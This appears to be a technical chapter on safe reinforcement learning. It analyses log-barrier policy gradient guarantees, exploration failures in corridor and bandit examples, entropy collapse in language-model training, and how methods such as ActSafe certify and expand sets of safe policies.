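The linear approximation in the proof uses the learner's own data, but the lemma needs it to be accurate where $\pi^*$ goes. The transfer error is its mean squared error on the states and actions of the optimal policy:

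$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi^*}\Big[\big(A(s,a)-w^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon_{\text{bias}},$$

where $w$ is the best fit on the learner's own states. The condition must hold for reward and for slack. With a separate score for each action in each state, the fit is exact and the error is zero, provided that the policy visits every relevant state at least occasionally. Policies with fewer parameters usually leave an error, and Ni and Kamgarpour show that a richer class of policies reduces it.

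The hall example shows what happens when the policy class is too limited. The barrier gradient is zero at $\theta=0.2995$, yet the best safe policy, at $\theta=0.6$, earns 8, about 2 more than the policy at $\theta=0.2995$. The other two terms of the lemma come to only 0.01, so the transfer error must account for the rest. A small error is enough, because the slack at that point is 0.0005 and the factor $1+\eta/(d-J_c)$ is 21. The theorem has to cover cases with even less slack, so it divides by $(1-\gamma)^3$ where the lemma divides by $1-\gamma$.

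A richer policy class would connect the two safe ranges. Suppose the robot could choose its route at random, taking $\theta=0.2$ with probability 0.9 and $\theta=0.6$ with probability 0.1. Its expected collisions would be $0.9\times0.10+0.1\times0.20=0.11$, below the limit of 0.2. Because the limit applies to expected cost, the robot could raise the probability of the right-hand route step by step until it reached $\theta=0.6$, without ever deploying an unsafe policy.

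Random policies also let a learner sample a route without knowing how many collisions it causes. If the safe route averages 0.10 collisions, even a route that causes 10 fits within the limit when the robot takes it about once in a hundred episodes. So a log-barrier learner can sometimes try an unknown option, whereas the safety limit keeps the pessimistic robot from trying the side door. But the limit may hold the option's probability near 0.01, where the eigenvalue is only 0.02, and this can lower the constant on which the optimality guarantee depends.

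### A corridor where the run stops at once

Recall the corridor of 20 pairs of doors, in which one wrong choice ends the episode and the only reward, of 1, lies at the far end. Let the choices have no effect on cost, so that every policy is safe with the same slack. Start with a policy that picks each door with probability 1/2. Its return is $2^{-20}$, about $10^{-6}$. The best policy earns 1. (Discounting with $\gamma=0.99$ lowers both returns by less than a fifth.)

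Raising the score of the correct door in any one state improves the return at a rate of $2^{-21}$, and so does lowering the score of the wrong door. With 40 scores in all, the gradient has length $\sqrt{40}\times2^{-21}$, or about $3\times10^{-6}$. The barrier adds nothing to the gradient because the slack is constant. With $\eta=0.01$, LB-SGD stops when the estimated gradient is at most 0.005. The true gradient is more than a thousand times smaller, and the theorem requires enough data to estimate it to within $\eta/4=0.0025$. The run therefore almost certainly ends at its first test, with its initial policy.

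Switching off the stopping test would hardly help. To keep its steps safe, LB-SGD limits the step size, the factor that multiplies the gradient. At $\gamma=0.99$ this factor is at most $5\times10^{-5}$, so even with exact gradients the learner would need at least two billion steps to get close to the best policy. With estimated gradients it would rarely see a reward, because a batch of 3,000 episodes has about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

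This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound holds but is too loose here to be informative. The scores can represent any policy, so the transfer error is zero, and the constant slack is not a problem. The bound is loose because $\mu_F$ is very small. The policy reaches the last pair of doors with probability $2^{-19}$, and after discounting, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is about $8\times10^{-9}$. Even with the exact gradient and $G=1$, Lemma 4.10 gives an upper bound of over 300 on the shortfall, which is actually below 1. The theorem's own term $\eta/\mu_F$ exceeds a million. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require $\eta\approx8\times10^{-10}$, which would push $\eta^{-6}/\mu_F$, only part of the sample bound, above $10^{62}$.

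Keeping the door probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 makes $\mu_F$ positive but no more useful. The assumption must hold for every safe policy in the set, including one that picks the correct door with probability only 0.01. The smallest eigenvalue for that policy is around $10^{-42}$, so $\mu_F$ can be no larger than that.

Ni and Kamgarpour draw the same connection. They say that the Fisher assumption ensures adequate exploration, and that a small $\mu_F$ or a large transfer error keeps the algorithm from the optimal policy. A reward-greedy learner does not deliberately try to improve either quantity. In As and colleagues' sparse-reward experiments, a greedy baseline did much worse than ActSafe. This result fits Ni and Kamgarpour's warning but does not test the theorem, because the baseline plans with a learned model and nobody checked whether it met the theorem's assumptions.

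### Why it helps to start in many places

Suppose instead that each episode begins at one of the 20 pairs of doors, chosen uniformly. One episode in twenty then starts next to the reward and earns it half the time. This makes the gradient large enough that the stopping test doesn't end training, and most of the gradient is for the choices at the last few doors. Once the policy has learned those, the choices at the doors before them have a larger effect on the expected reward, so learning works backwards from the reward.

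| With $\gamma=0.99$ | Every episode starts at the first doors | Episodes start anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient, random policy | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.04 |
| Smallest non-zero eigenvalue, random policy | $8\times10^{-9}$ | $2.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| The same, worst policy with probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99 | about $10^{-42}$ | about $10^{-5}$ |

The last row improves so much because every state now gets at least $(1-\gamma)/20$ of the discounted time under any policy.

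Older theory describes this effect as distribution mismatch. In a bound that Ni and Kamgarpour take from Agarwal and colleagues, the approximation error on the optimal policy's states is at most

$$\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{(1-\gamma)\,\rho(s)}$$

times the error on the learner's own states. Here $d^{\pi^*}(s)$ is the share of discounted time that $\pi^*$ spends in state $s$, and $\rho(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts there. With uniform starts in the corridor the factor is below 20. If every episode starts at the first doors, $\rho(s)$ is zero at the other nineteen and the factor is infinite. Wendl and colleagues make the general point about safe methods that focus on optimisation, among them log-barrier and primal-dual methods: they "often lack optimality except under assumptions on the initial state distribution".

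Whoever runs the training, not the algorithm, chooses the distribution of starting states, and their options depend on the setting. In a simulator, an episode can begin in any state. With a real robot, someone has to carry it to the far end of the corridor to start an episode there, and a state such as high speed close to a wall may be impossible to set up safely.

Changing the starting states also changes the problem, because expected cost and return are averages over them. A policy certified for the usual start may be unsafe under the new mixture. A policy can also pass under the mixture but be unsafe from the usual start, which is easier to miss. For example, a policy that causes 0.3 collisions from the usual start and 0.1 from each of 19 others has an average of 0.11, so it passes a limit of 0.2. Similarly, in the corridor, a return shortfall that averages $\varepsilon$ over 20 starts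 can hide a shortfall of $20\varepsilon$ from the first doors.

### Reading the rate

The full sample bound, leaving out logarithms, is proportional to

$$\mu_F^{-1}\;\varepsilon^{-6}\;\ell^{-6m}\;(1-\gamma)^{-(10+12m)},$$

where $m$ is the number of constraints. The $\varepsilon^{-6}$ comes from setting $\eta=\varepsilon$. The proof then needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ gradient steps and about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes for each, since accurate estimates take more data when the policy is close to the limit. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the bound by $2^6=64$.

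The dependence on $\gamma$ is much steeper. Halving $1-\gamma$ makes the learner look about twice as far ahead, and with one constraint it multiplies the bound by $2^{22}$ (roughly 4.2 million). At $\gamma=0.99$, adding a second constraint multiplies the bound by $10^{24}$ through this factor alone. Halving $\mu_F$ with $\varepsilon$ fixed doubles the bound, but it also doubles the term $\varepsilon/\mu_F$ in the achieved accuracy. Keeping that term fixed requires halving $\varepsilon$ too, and the bound then grows 128-fold.

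These are upper bounds, and real runs can need far fewer samples. Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD in a 6-by-6 gridworld with two constraints, $\gamma=0.7$ and $\eta=0.01$. Even for a single constraint, the bound's factors in $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ alone would give about $3\times10^{23}$ samples. By step 4,000, or 12 million episodes at 3,000 per step, the policy was within about 0.02 of the safety limit and close to the optimal policy. But exploration was easy because the agent slipped in a random direction one time in ten, so it kept reaching neighbouring cells whatever its policy. The result shows that the bound is loose, but provides little evidence about corridors.

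Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether a different algorithm or a tighter analysis could improve the rate under the same safety requirement. They name lower bounds, which state how much data every method must use, as future work. Their later paper, *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026), proves a matching lower bound, but for a different problem. In that problem, the learner first trains on a family of related tasks in simulation, where violations do no harm, and then adapts safely to a new task from the same family. The learner needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples of the new task, multiplied by a measure of how varied the family is, and one policy that is safe, with some margin, on every task in the family.

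The 2026 paper also compares the $\varepsilon^{-6}$ sample complexity of LB-SGD with that of methods that learn a model of the environment. Some of those methods keep every policy safe during learning with about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. So safety during learning does not by itself require $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples, at least when states and actions are few enough to count. Whether a policy gradient method that learns no model needs that many is still an open question.

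Rates near $\varepsilon^{-2}$ also appear in work with a weaker safety guarantee. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm whose final policy has no violation after about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, for $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a constant $\zeta$ that measures how much room the constraints leave. This matches a known lower bound, but the policies deployed during learning may be unsafe. Improving the accuracy from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many episodes under this bound, compared with a million times as many samples under the bound for LB-SGD.

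## Keeping better actions from dropping out of the policy

In the corridor of doors, the gradient is tiny from the start. A learner can also start with a useful gradient and lose it, when a few unlucky rewards lower a good action's probability so much that the learner rarely tries it again. This can happen even without long episodes or a safety limit. The simplest setting is a bandit, a problem with one state in which the learner picks one of $K$ actions each round and receives a noisy reward.

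### How a good action becomes rare

For two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient was $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the better action. If the mean rewards differ by $\Delta$, a softmax policy earns on average $p\Delta$ more per round than it would by always choosing the worse action, so the gradient with respect to the better action's score is $p(1-p)\Delta$. With $\Delta=0.1$, the gradient is 0.025 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p=0.01$.

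Recovery is slow even with exact gradients. If the learning rate $\alpha$, which scales each step, is 0.1, raising the best action's probability $p$ from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 5,400 rounds. Starting from 0.001, it takes about 51,000. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for noisy gradients in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. In their example, the expected shortfall stays at 90% or more of the gap between the two best actions for a time inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability.

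A real learner sees only one noisy reward $R$ in each round. The stochastic gradient bandit algorithm, the simplest policy gradient method for this setting, raises the score of the action $a$ it used by $\alpha(1-\pi(a))R$ and lowers the score of every other action $b$ by $\alpha\,\pi(b)R$. Suppose the better action gives +1 with probability 0.55 and −1 otherwise, while the other always gives 0. The scores change only when the learner uses the better action. In about 2% of runs, its first five uses all give −1. Those five rewards cut the probability $p$ of choosing the better action from 0.5 to about 0.025 with $\alpha=0.5$, but only to 0.43 with $\alpha=0.05$.

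Once $p$ is small, each further −1 divides it by about $e^{2\alpha}$, so the expected wait until the next use grows by a factor of 2.7 at $\alpha=0.5$ but only 1.1 at $\alpha=0.05$. The chance that the −1s ever outnumber the +1s by $m$ is $(0.45/0.55)^m$, or about $e^{-0.2m}$, and the wait at that point is proportional to $e^{2\alpha m}$. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how much such runs add to the expected loss, proportional to $e^{(2\alpha-0.2)m}$. When $\alpha$ is below 0.1, this shrinks as $m$ grows, so long waits are too rare to matter much. Above 0.1 it grows, and a few very unlucky runs dominate the expected loss. The critical learning rate is therefore close to $\Delta$.

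In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) prove that two-action bandits have such a threshold. Below it, expected cumulative regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$. At $\alpha=\Delta/2$ with $\Delta=0.1$, their bound is about 81 over 20,000 rounds, whereas choosing at random would give an expected regret of 1,000. Above the threshold, regret can grow roughly like $\sqrt T$ at $\alpha=2\Delta$ and like $T^{0.8}$ at $\alpha=5\Delta$. They also ran the algorithm 10,000 times at each of four learning rates, with $\Delta=0.1$ and noisy rewards for both actions. The table gives the share of runs that had done worse than random choice by each point.

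| Learning rate | After 5,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta/2$ | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| $\Delta$ | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| $2\Delta$ | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| $5\Delta$ | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

Quadrupling the training time removes more than 90% of the failures at the smallest learning rate, but only about a fifth at the largest. However, a small learning rate slows the runs that go well, and $\Delta$ isn't known in advance. For two actions, Baudry and colleagues suggest a learning rate of $\alpha=\sqrt{\log T/T}$, which keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{T\log T}$ for any $\Delta$. For 20,000 rounds, this rate is about 0.022.

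### What the convergence theorems promise

Mei and colleagues claimed that when the stochastic gradient bandit algorithm has a small fixed learning rate, the probability of the best action tends to 1 in almost every run. This is because an action's probability cannot fall faster than in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far. Since the sum of $1/t$ over all rounds is infinite, the learner uses every action infinitely often. But the sum grows slowly, so the learner uses an action with probability $1/t$ only about seven times between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000.

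The first claim holds, although its original proof needed a correction. It is compatible with the failures in the table because it puts no limit on how long convergence can take. *Small steps no more* extends the claim to any learning rate, also without a time limit.

The second claim is that the expected shortfall after $t$ rounds is at most $C/t$, where the constant $C$ depends on $p$, the lowest probability that the best action reaches during a run. Baudry and colleagues found that the proof treats $p$ as independent of the shortfall. The two are linked, since runs in which the best action becomes rare also have a large shortfall. A repaired proof requires the average of $1/p^2$ over runs to stay bounded, which is not guaranteed by $p$ staying positive in each run. If $p$ falls to 0.001 in one run in ten thousand, that run alone adds 100 to the average.

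Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *How Log-Barrier Helps Exploration in Policy Optimization*, argue that the average may be infinite, which would leave the bound empty. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, calls the flaw a small issue and expects a corrected argument to give regret that grows like a power of $\log T$. His own theorem proves regret of that kind by a different route, for learning rates up to

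$$\alpha=\frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(TK)},$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest gaps to the best action. The regret is then of order $K\log K\log T/\alpha$.

This is a finite-time guarantee, but the time can be very long. With ten actions, gaps from 0.1 to 1 and a million rounds, the theorem requires a learning rate of about $5\times10^{-6}$. The regret bound is then about 60 million, even without its constant factor, although no learner could lose more than one million in that time.

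Part of the difficulty lies in the algorithm rather than the proof. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time version of policy gradient on a problem with one best action, one that is worse by a small $\Delta$, and many that are much worse. At first, the learner mostly shifts probability away from the bad actions. The scores of the two good actions rise, but noise makes one rise faster, and the learner then uses that action more, which raises its score further. By the time the bad actions have almost no probability, one of the good actions has nearly all of it, and that may be the slightly worse one. Unless the learning rate is as small as order $\Delta^2$, expected regret is proportional to the number of rounds. This does not happen when there are only two actions, so a rate near $\Delta$ is enough in that case.

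Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove logarithmic regret for learning rates below about $2\Delta/K$, the threshold that Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. This threshold is much larger than $\Delta^2$ when $K$ is moderate, but the bound has a constant that grows exponentially with $K$. For ten actions with equal gaps of 0.1, unit noise and half the permitted learning rate, the constant is about 11 million. Since the learner can lose at most 0.1 per unit of time, the bound is uninformative for the first 100 million units. The large constant also explains why the result doesn't contradict Lattimore's example. For a given number of actions, his example produces proportional regret only up to a certain horizon, and the bound is too loose to rule out such regret within that horizon.

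### Baselines and entropy bonuses

As in the example from Chung and colleagues, a worse action gains probability with each use if its reward exceeds the baseline. A better baseline prevents this. Suppose two actions always give rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the learner subtracts the policy's current average reward. That average lies between the two rewards, so each use of the second action lowers its probability. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* that, with this baseline and noise-free rewards, the best action's probability rises in every round from some round onward. Without the baseline, that probability still tends to 1, but it continues to fall in some rounds.

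When rewards are noisy, a baseline can slow a learner's recovery from an unfavourable start. Mei and colleagues simulated ten actions, with the best one starting at probability 0.02 or 0.03, and used the average of past rewards as the baseline. The learner recovered more slowly than it did without a baseline. It had mostly used one of the worse actions, so the baseline was close to that action's reward, and each use of the best action received only a little credit.

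Practitioners more often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being random. For two actions, the entropy $-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ is 0.69 when each has probability 0.5 and 0.056 when one has probability 0.01. But the bonus's gradient also vanishes as an action becomes rare. Cesani and colleagues list a guarantee for entropy regularization with sampled rewards, but it assumes that no action's probability ever approaches zero, which is what the bonus would have to ensure.

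### A log barrier on action probabilities

Cesani and colleagues replace the entropy bonus with a log barrier. It uses the same mathematics as the barrier on expected cost, but applies it to the probability of each action. Written with the barrier weight $\eta$ as before, the learner maximises

$$\Phi(\theta)=J_r(\pi_\theta)+\eta\sum_{a}\log\pi_\theta(a).$$

The derivative of the barrier term with respect to an action's score is $\eta(1-K\pi(a))$, which tends to $\eta$ rather than zero as the action becomes rare. The table compares the barrier term with an entropy bonus for two actions and $\Delta=0.1$. Both weights are set so that the worse action would end up with a probability of 1%.

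| Probability of the better action | Gradient from reward | Added by the entropy bonus | Added by the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00099 | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00101 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000003 | 0.00101 |

The barrier also makes a small gradient more informative. The reward part of the best action's gradient is never negative, so the whole gradient for its score is at least $\eta(1-K\pi(a^*))$. Rearranging gives

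$$\pi(a^*)\ge\frac1K\Big(1-\frac{\|\nabla\Phi(\theta)\|}{\eta}\Big).$$

If the exact gradient is shorter than $\eta/2$, the best action therefore has a probability of at least $1/(2K)$. (With $K-1$ free scores, the barrier term is $\eta$ times the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, so it supports directly what the guarantee for LB-SGD had to assume.)

Cesani and colleagues prove two bounds on the number of samples needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$. If the average of $1/p^2$ stays bounded, the final policy reaches this accuracy after about $1/\varepsilon$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without that assumption, the bound is of order $\varepsilon^{-7}$ and applies to the average over all deployed policies rather than to the last one. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first bound by ten and the second by ten million. Doubling the number of actions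 multiplies the second by about 360. They suspect that their analysis is loose, and cite a log-barrier method with momentum that needs only about $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$ samples.

In simulations with 100 runs per setting, the barrier method found the best action among 100 and among 1,000, while the plain stochastic gradient settled on worse ones. With 10 and 100 actions, it also beat entropy regularization and the natural policy gradient, neither of which learned the optimal policy. In these comparisons, the smallest gap and the learning rate were both 0.1. The conjectured threshold $2\Delta/K$ would be 0.02 for 10 actions and 0.002 for 100, so the plain method ran at a rate where failures are expected. The simulations are good evidence that the barrier method works with large learning rates, but weaker evidence that it beats a plain gradient with a well-chosen rate.

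The barrier does not help in the corridor of doors. Its term is largest when all actions are equally likely, and the learner there already starts with a probability of 1/2 for each door. The barrier keeps actions available in the states the policy visits, but it does not lead the policy to new states.

### Falling entropy in language models

Policies can also lose their randomness in much larger systems. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured entropy while training language models on mathematics and coding problems. Without measures to preserve it, entropy fell sharply early in training, and performance levelled off as entropy approached zero. They fitted the relation $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$ between performance $R$ and entropy $H$, with constants $a$ and $b$ for each model, which gives a predicted performance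 ceiling of $b-a$ at zero entropy.

This is evidence that reward-driven training can use up a policy's random exploration outside toy problems. It does not show that each model missed a better policy, because a learner that has found the best answer also has low entropy. In the two-action bandit, entropy is 0.056 both at $p=0.01$ and at $p=0.99$. The training also had no cost limit, so the measurement does not show how much randomness a learner could keep while staying within one.

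### How a cost budget limits random exploration

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, one action has a safety cost of 1 each time the agent uses it, and the safety budget is 0.05 per episode. If the policy picks this action with probability $p$ at every step, its expected cost is $100p$, so $p$ can be at most 0.0005. The agent then uses the action about once in 20 episodes. Estimating the action's mean reward to within 0.1, when single rewards vary by about 1, takes roughly 400 uses, or 8,000 episodes. If the rest of the policy already has an expected cost of 0.04, only 0.01 of the budget is left, and $p$ can be at most 0.0001.

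The budget also restricts harmless actions. Suppose there are 50 actions that have zero cost but that the agent has never tried. A pessimistic learner must allow for a cost of 1 per use, so their total probability can be at most 0.0005. If this is divided evenly, each action has a probability of 0.00001, or one use per 1,000 episodes. Collecting 400 uses of every action would take 400,000 episodes.

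A barrier on action probabilities can conflict with this limit because it pushes up the probability of every rare action, regardless of cost. With the weight used in the table above, the worse action keeps a probability of 1%. If that is the costly action, the agent takes it once per episode on average, which is 20 times the budget. Making the barrier 20 times weaker would lower the probability to about 0.05%, but would equally weaken the push that brings good actions back. A barrier on expected cost would keep the costly action rare, but the learner needs data to identify that action.

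Directed exploration uses the budget better because the learner can choose data that show which actions are safe. The robot in the hall did this when it used data at $\theta=0.2$ to certify $\theta=0.25$. Once the learner certifies that one of the 50 untried actions has zero cost, the budget no longer restricts that action, and its permitted probability rises from 0.00001 to 1.

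## Enlarging the set of policies known to be safe

A learner can also be stuck at a poor policy because it does not yet have the data to show that a better one is safe, as with the robot that never went through the side door. Expansion means collecting data to add policies to the pessimistic safe set. This set contains the policies shown to be safe under every plausible model, either directly from the data or because they are close to a policy already shown to be safe.

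### How trying a route raises its limit

Suppose a robot makes one delivery per episode, with a limit of 0.2 expected collisions. Route A earns a reward of 0.5 and never causes a collision. Route C earns a reward of 1 and causes a collision on one drive in ten, so it is safe and earns twice as much as A. The robot knows only that a drive on C causes at most one collision. If it takes C with probability $q$ and A otherwise, its expected number of collisions could be as high as $q$, so $q$ can be at most 0.2.

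Driving on C supplies the missing data. After $n$ drives with an average cost of $\hat c$, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true cost at 95% confidence,

$$u_n=\hat c+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}},$$

and the robot may take C with probability up to $0.2/u_n$. The table assumes that the observed average equals the true cost of 0.1.

| Drives on C | Upper bound on its cost | Permitted probability of C | Expected return per episode |
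|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 185 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.00 |

A robot that updates its limit at these points takes C every time after about 330 episodes. Its return rises at every stage, and its true expected cost never exceeds 0.1. However, Hoeffding's bound holds only for one sample size chosen in advance. To update at all four sizes, the robot must divide the 5% chance of error among them, and it then needs about 254 drives instead of 185.

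If a reward-greedy robot believes that C returns 0.4, taking C one time in five lowers its estimated return from 0.5 to 0.48. It may therefore stay on A and never try C, even though the safety limit permits these drives. A robot that is optimistic about reward would try C as long as a return of 1 there is plausible.

### When only a detour gives the data

Now suppose the operator forbids every route whose own worst plausible cost exceeds 0.2. The robot can no longer try C, even rarely. But it knows that a slow route, D, is safe and gives a reward of 0.1. D runs beside the crossing that makes C dangerous, so each drive on D shows whether the robot would have had a collision on C.

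A robot that is optimistic about reward never picks D. It already knows D's reward, so even the most favourable plausible model gives D 0.1, against 0.5 for A. C looks best but is off limits, so the robot drives on A forever and learns nothing about C. A robot that tries to expand its safe set drives on D, because no other permitted route gives data on C. As and colleagues make the same point about optimism and about Thompson sampling, which plans with a model drawn at random from the plausible ones. Both methods seek reward without addressing the need to enlarge the safe set.

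Driving 185 times on D instead of A loses 74 in reward. C then earns 0.5 more per episode than A, so the robot needs another 148 episodes to make up the loss, and in a run shorter than 333 episodes it would have done better to stay on A. The robot also has only about an even chance of certifying C after 185 drives, because the observed average must be 0.1 or lower. After 400 drives the chance is about 98%.

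### A log-barrier learner without expansion

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) divides safe exploration into three tasks: estimating a pessimistic set of safe policies, improving the policy within that set, and expanding the set. Its method, CERL, mainly addresses the first two. According to the paper, expansion generally requires "some form of pure exploration".

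CERL learns a model of the environment from camera images. The model is an ensemble of neural networks, which tend to disagree where data are scarce. CERL treats each network $f_i$ as one plausible model and judges a policy by the highest cost that any of them predicts. It then uses LB-SGD, the optimiser that Ni and Kamgarpour analysed, to maximise

$$J_r(\pi,f)+\eta\,\log\Big(d-\max_i J_c(\pi,f_i)\Big).$$

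(The paper prints a minus sign before $\eta$, which would suit a minimisation problem.) No term in this objective rewards a policy for gathering data that would make the networks agree. The certified set can still grow as a by-product of learning, but mostly around policies that already appear to earn high reward.

The test used Safety-Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots navigate among obstacles. Each 1,000-step episode has a budget of 25 units of cost. In three tasks with five random seeds each, only CERL stayed within the budget throughout learning. The other methods were LAMBDA, which also learns a model from images but handles the constraint with a penalty, and CPO, a standard method that learns no model. Both took roughly 1.5 million of the 5 million training steps to satisfy the constraint. At the end of training, CERL's return matched LAMBDA's in two tasks and was slightly lower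 in the third.

A greedy log-barrier learner doesn't always get stuck on a suboptimal policy. Safety-Gym by default rewards the robot for every bit of progress towards its goal, so a robot that seeks these rewards passes through many of the states it needs to learn about without deliberately exploring.

### How ActSafe certifies a policy

ActSafe adds the missing expansion step. Its theory assumes that the reward and cost functions are known and only the dynamics are unknown, so a policy's cost is uncertain only because the agent doesn't know where its actions lead. The next state is $f^*(s,a)$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

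As before, a model is plausible if it stays within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the best guess $\mu_n$ everywhere. The error bar $\sigma_n$ shrinks with data, unlike the noise $\sigma$. ActSafe keeps only the set $\mathcal M_n$ of models that have been plausible after every episode so far. The theory uses a Gaussian process and assumes that the true dynamics are smooth, with a known bound on their complexity. Under this assumption, the true dynamics remain in $\mathcal M_n$ in all episodes with probability at least $1-\delta$.

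The pessimistic cost of a policy is $P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi,f)$. ActSafe starts from a set $\mathcal S_0$ of policies known to be safe and adds a policy $\pi$ if some certified policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d .$$

This is SafeOpt's rule with policies in place of settings. The distance $D$ takes the place of the Lipschitz term and bounds how much more $\pi$ can cost than $\pi'$:

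$$D(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[\min\{L_c\Delta_t,\,2C_{\max}\}+T\,C_{\max}\min\{L_f\Delta_t/\sigma,\,1\}\Big].$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions in state $s_t$, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step, and $L_c$ and $L_f$ limit how fast the cost and the dynamics can change. The first term accounts for the immediate effect of a different action on cost. The second accounts for later effects, since the action may lead to a different state, from which every remaining step could incur the maximum cost.

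The second term makes the rule very cautious. For example, with episodes of 100 steps, $C_{\max}=L_c=L_f=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the distance between two policies that differ by $\Delta$ in every state is $100\Delta+100{,}000\Delta$. Starting from a certified policy with a slack of 0.1, the rule can then certify only policies whose actions differ from that policy's by at most about one millionth. Moving the action by 0.1 in every state would take about 100,000 successive certifications if the slack stayed the same. Policies that differ only in rarely visited states are much closer together, because $D$ averages over the states that $\pi'$ visits.

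### Exploring for information, then for reward

During the expansion phase, ActSafe ignores the task's reward. In each episode it deploys the policy

$$\pi_n=\arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal S_n}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}\;\mathbb E_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,\pi(s_t))\|\Big],$$

which is the certified policy that could pass through the most uncertain states and actions. The inner maximum is optimistic about the amount of uncertainty the policy will meet, while the restriction to $\mathcal S_n$ is pessimistic about cost. After each episode, ActSafe updates the model and the certified set.

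The new data lower the worst-case cost of certified policies, which increases their certified slack, the gap between that cost and the budget. Suppose a policy's true cost is 0.05, but its cost under the worst plausible model is 0.19. With a budget of 0.2, its certified slack is 0.01. If the data lower the worst-case cost to 0.08, the slack grows to 0.12, and we can use the policy to certify others that are twelve times as far away.

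This objective would send the robot along route D as long as the model's predictions about the crossing are uncertain. It would also send the robot around a harmless car park if the predictions there were uncertain, even if no useful route depended on them. ActSafe reduces uncertainty across all certified policies, whereas SafeOpt tests only settings that might be the best or might help certify new ones.

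After a fixed number $n^*$ of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximizing reward. The theoretical version picks the certified policy with the highest return under the least favourable plausible model. The practical version plans with the most favourable plausible model and keeps collecting data. Wendl and colleagues object to the low reward before this switch.

### What ActSafe's theorem guarantees

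Under the assumptions above, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe deploys during the run is safe (Theorem 4.8). This holds because the true dynamics are among the plausible models, so $P_n(\pi')$ is at least the true cost of $\pi'$. Adding $D(\pi,\pi')$ gives an upper limit on the cost of $\pi$, and ActSafe certifies $\pi$ only if that limit is within the budget.

The optimality part compares ActSafe with the best policy in a reachable set $\mathcal R^{\epsilon}_H(\mathcal S_0)$. This set starts as $\mathcal S_0$. Each of $H$ rounds then adds every policy $\pi$ for which some $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

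$$J_c(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d-\epsilon .$$

After enough episodes, ActSafe's chosen policy has a return within $\epsilon$ of the best in this set. In the hall with the pillar, a robot that starts on the left would be guaranteed a return within $\epsilon$ of 6, the best among the policies it can reach on the left, rather than within $\epsilon$ of 8, the best safe return. ActSafe's theory uses policies that assign one action to each state, so the robot can't cross the gap by taking the right-hand route with a small probability.

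This is a lower target than LB-SGD's, but ActSafe's theorem needs no assumption about the Fisher constant or the transfer error, because the method chooses which data to collect to reduce uncertainty.

The accuracy $\epsilon$ also limits how far the set can grow. If every starting policy has a slack of 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the condition holds only at distance zero. The reachable set is then $\mathcal S_0$, and the theorem guarantees a return close to that of the best starting policy. A useful guarantee requires $\epsilon$ to be well below the slack.

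### Why the episode bound grows with the sixth power of the horizon

The theorem's number of expansion episodes is the smallest $n^*$ with

$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4}\;\ge\;\frac{K\,(H+1)\,T^6}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\gamma_n$ is the maximum information gain, which measures how much one could learn about the dynamics from the data, and $K$ collects constants such as the number of state variables. Both $\gamma_n$ and $\beta_n$ grow with $n$, so the bound is finite only if $\gamma_n\beta_n^4$ grows slowly enough compared with the number of episodes.

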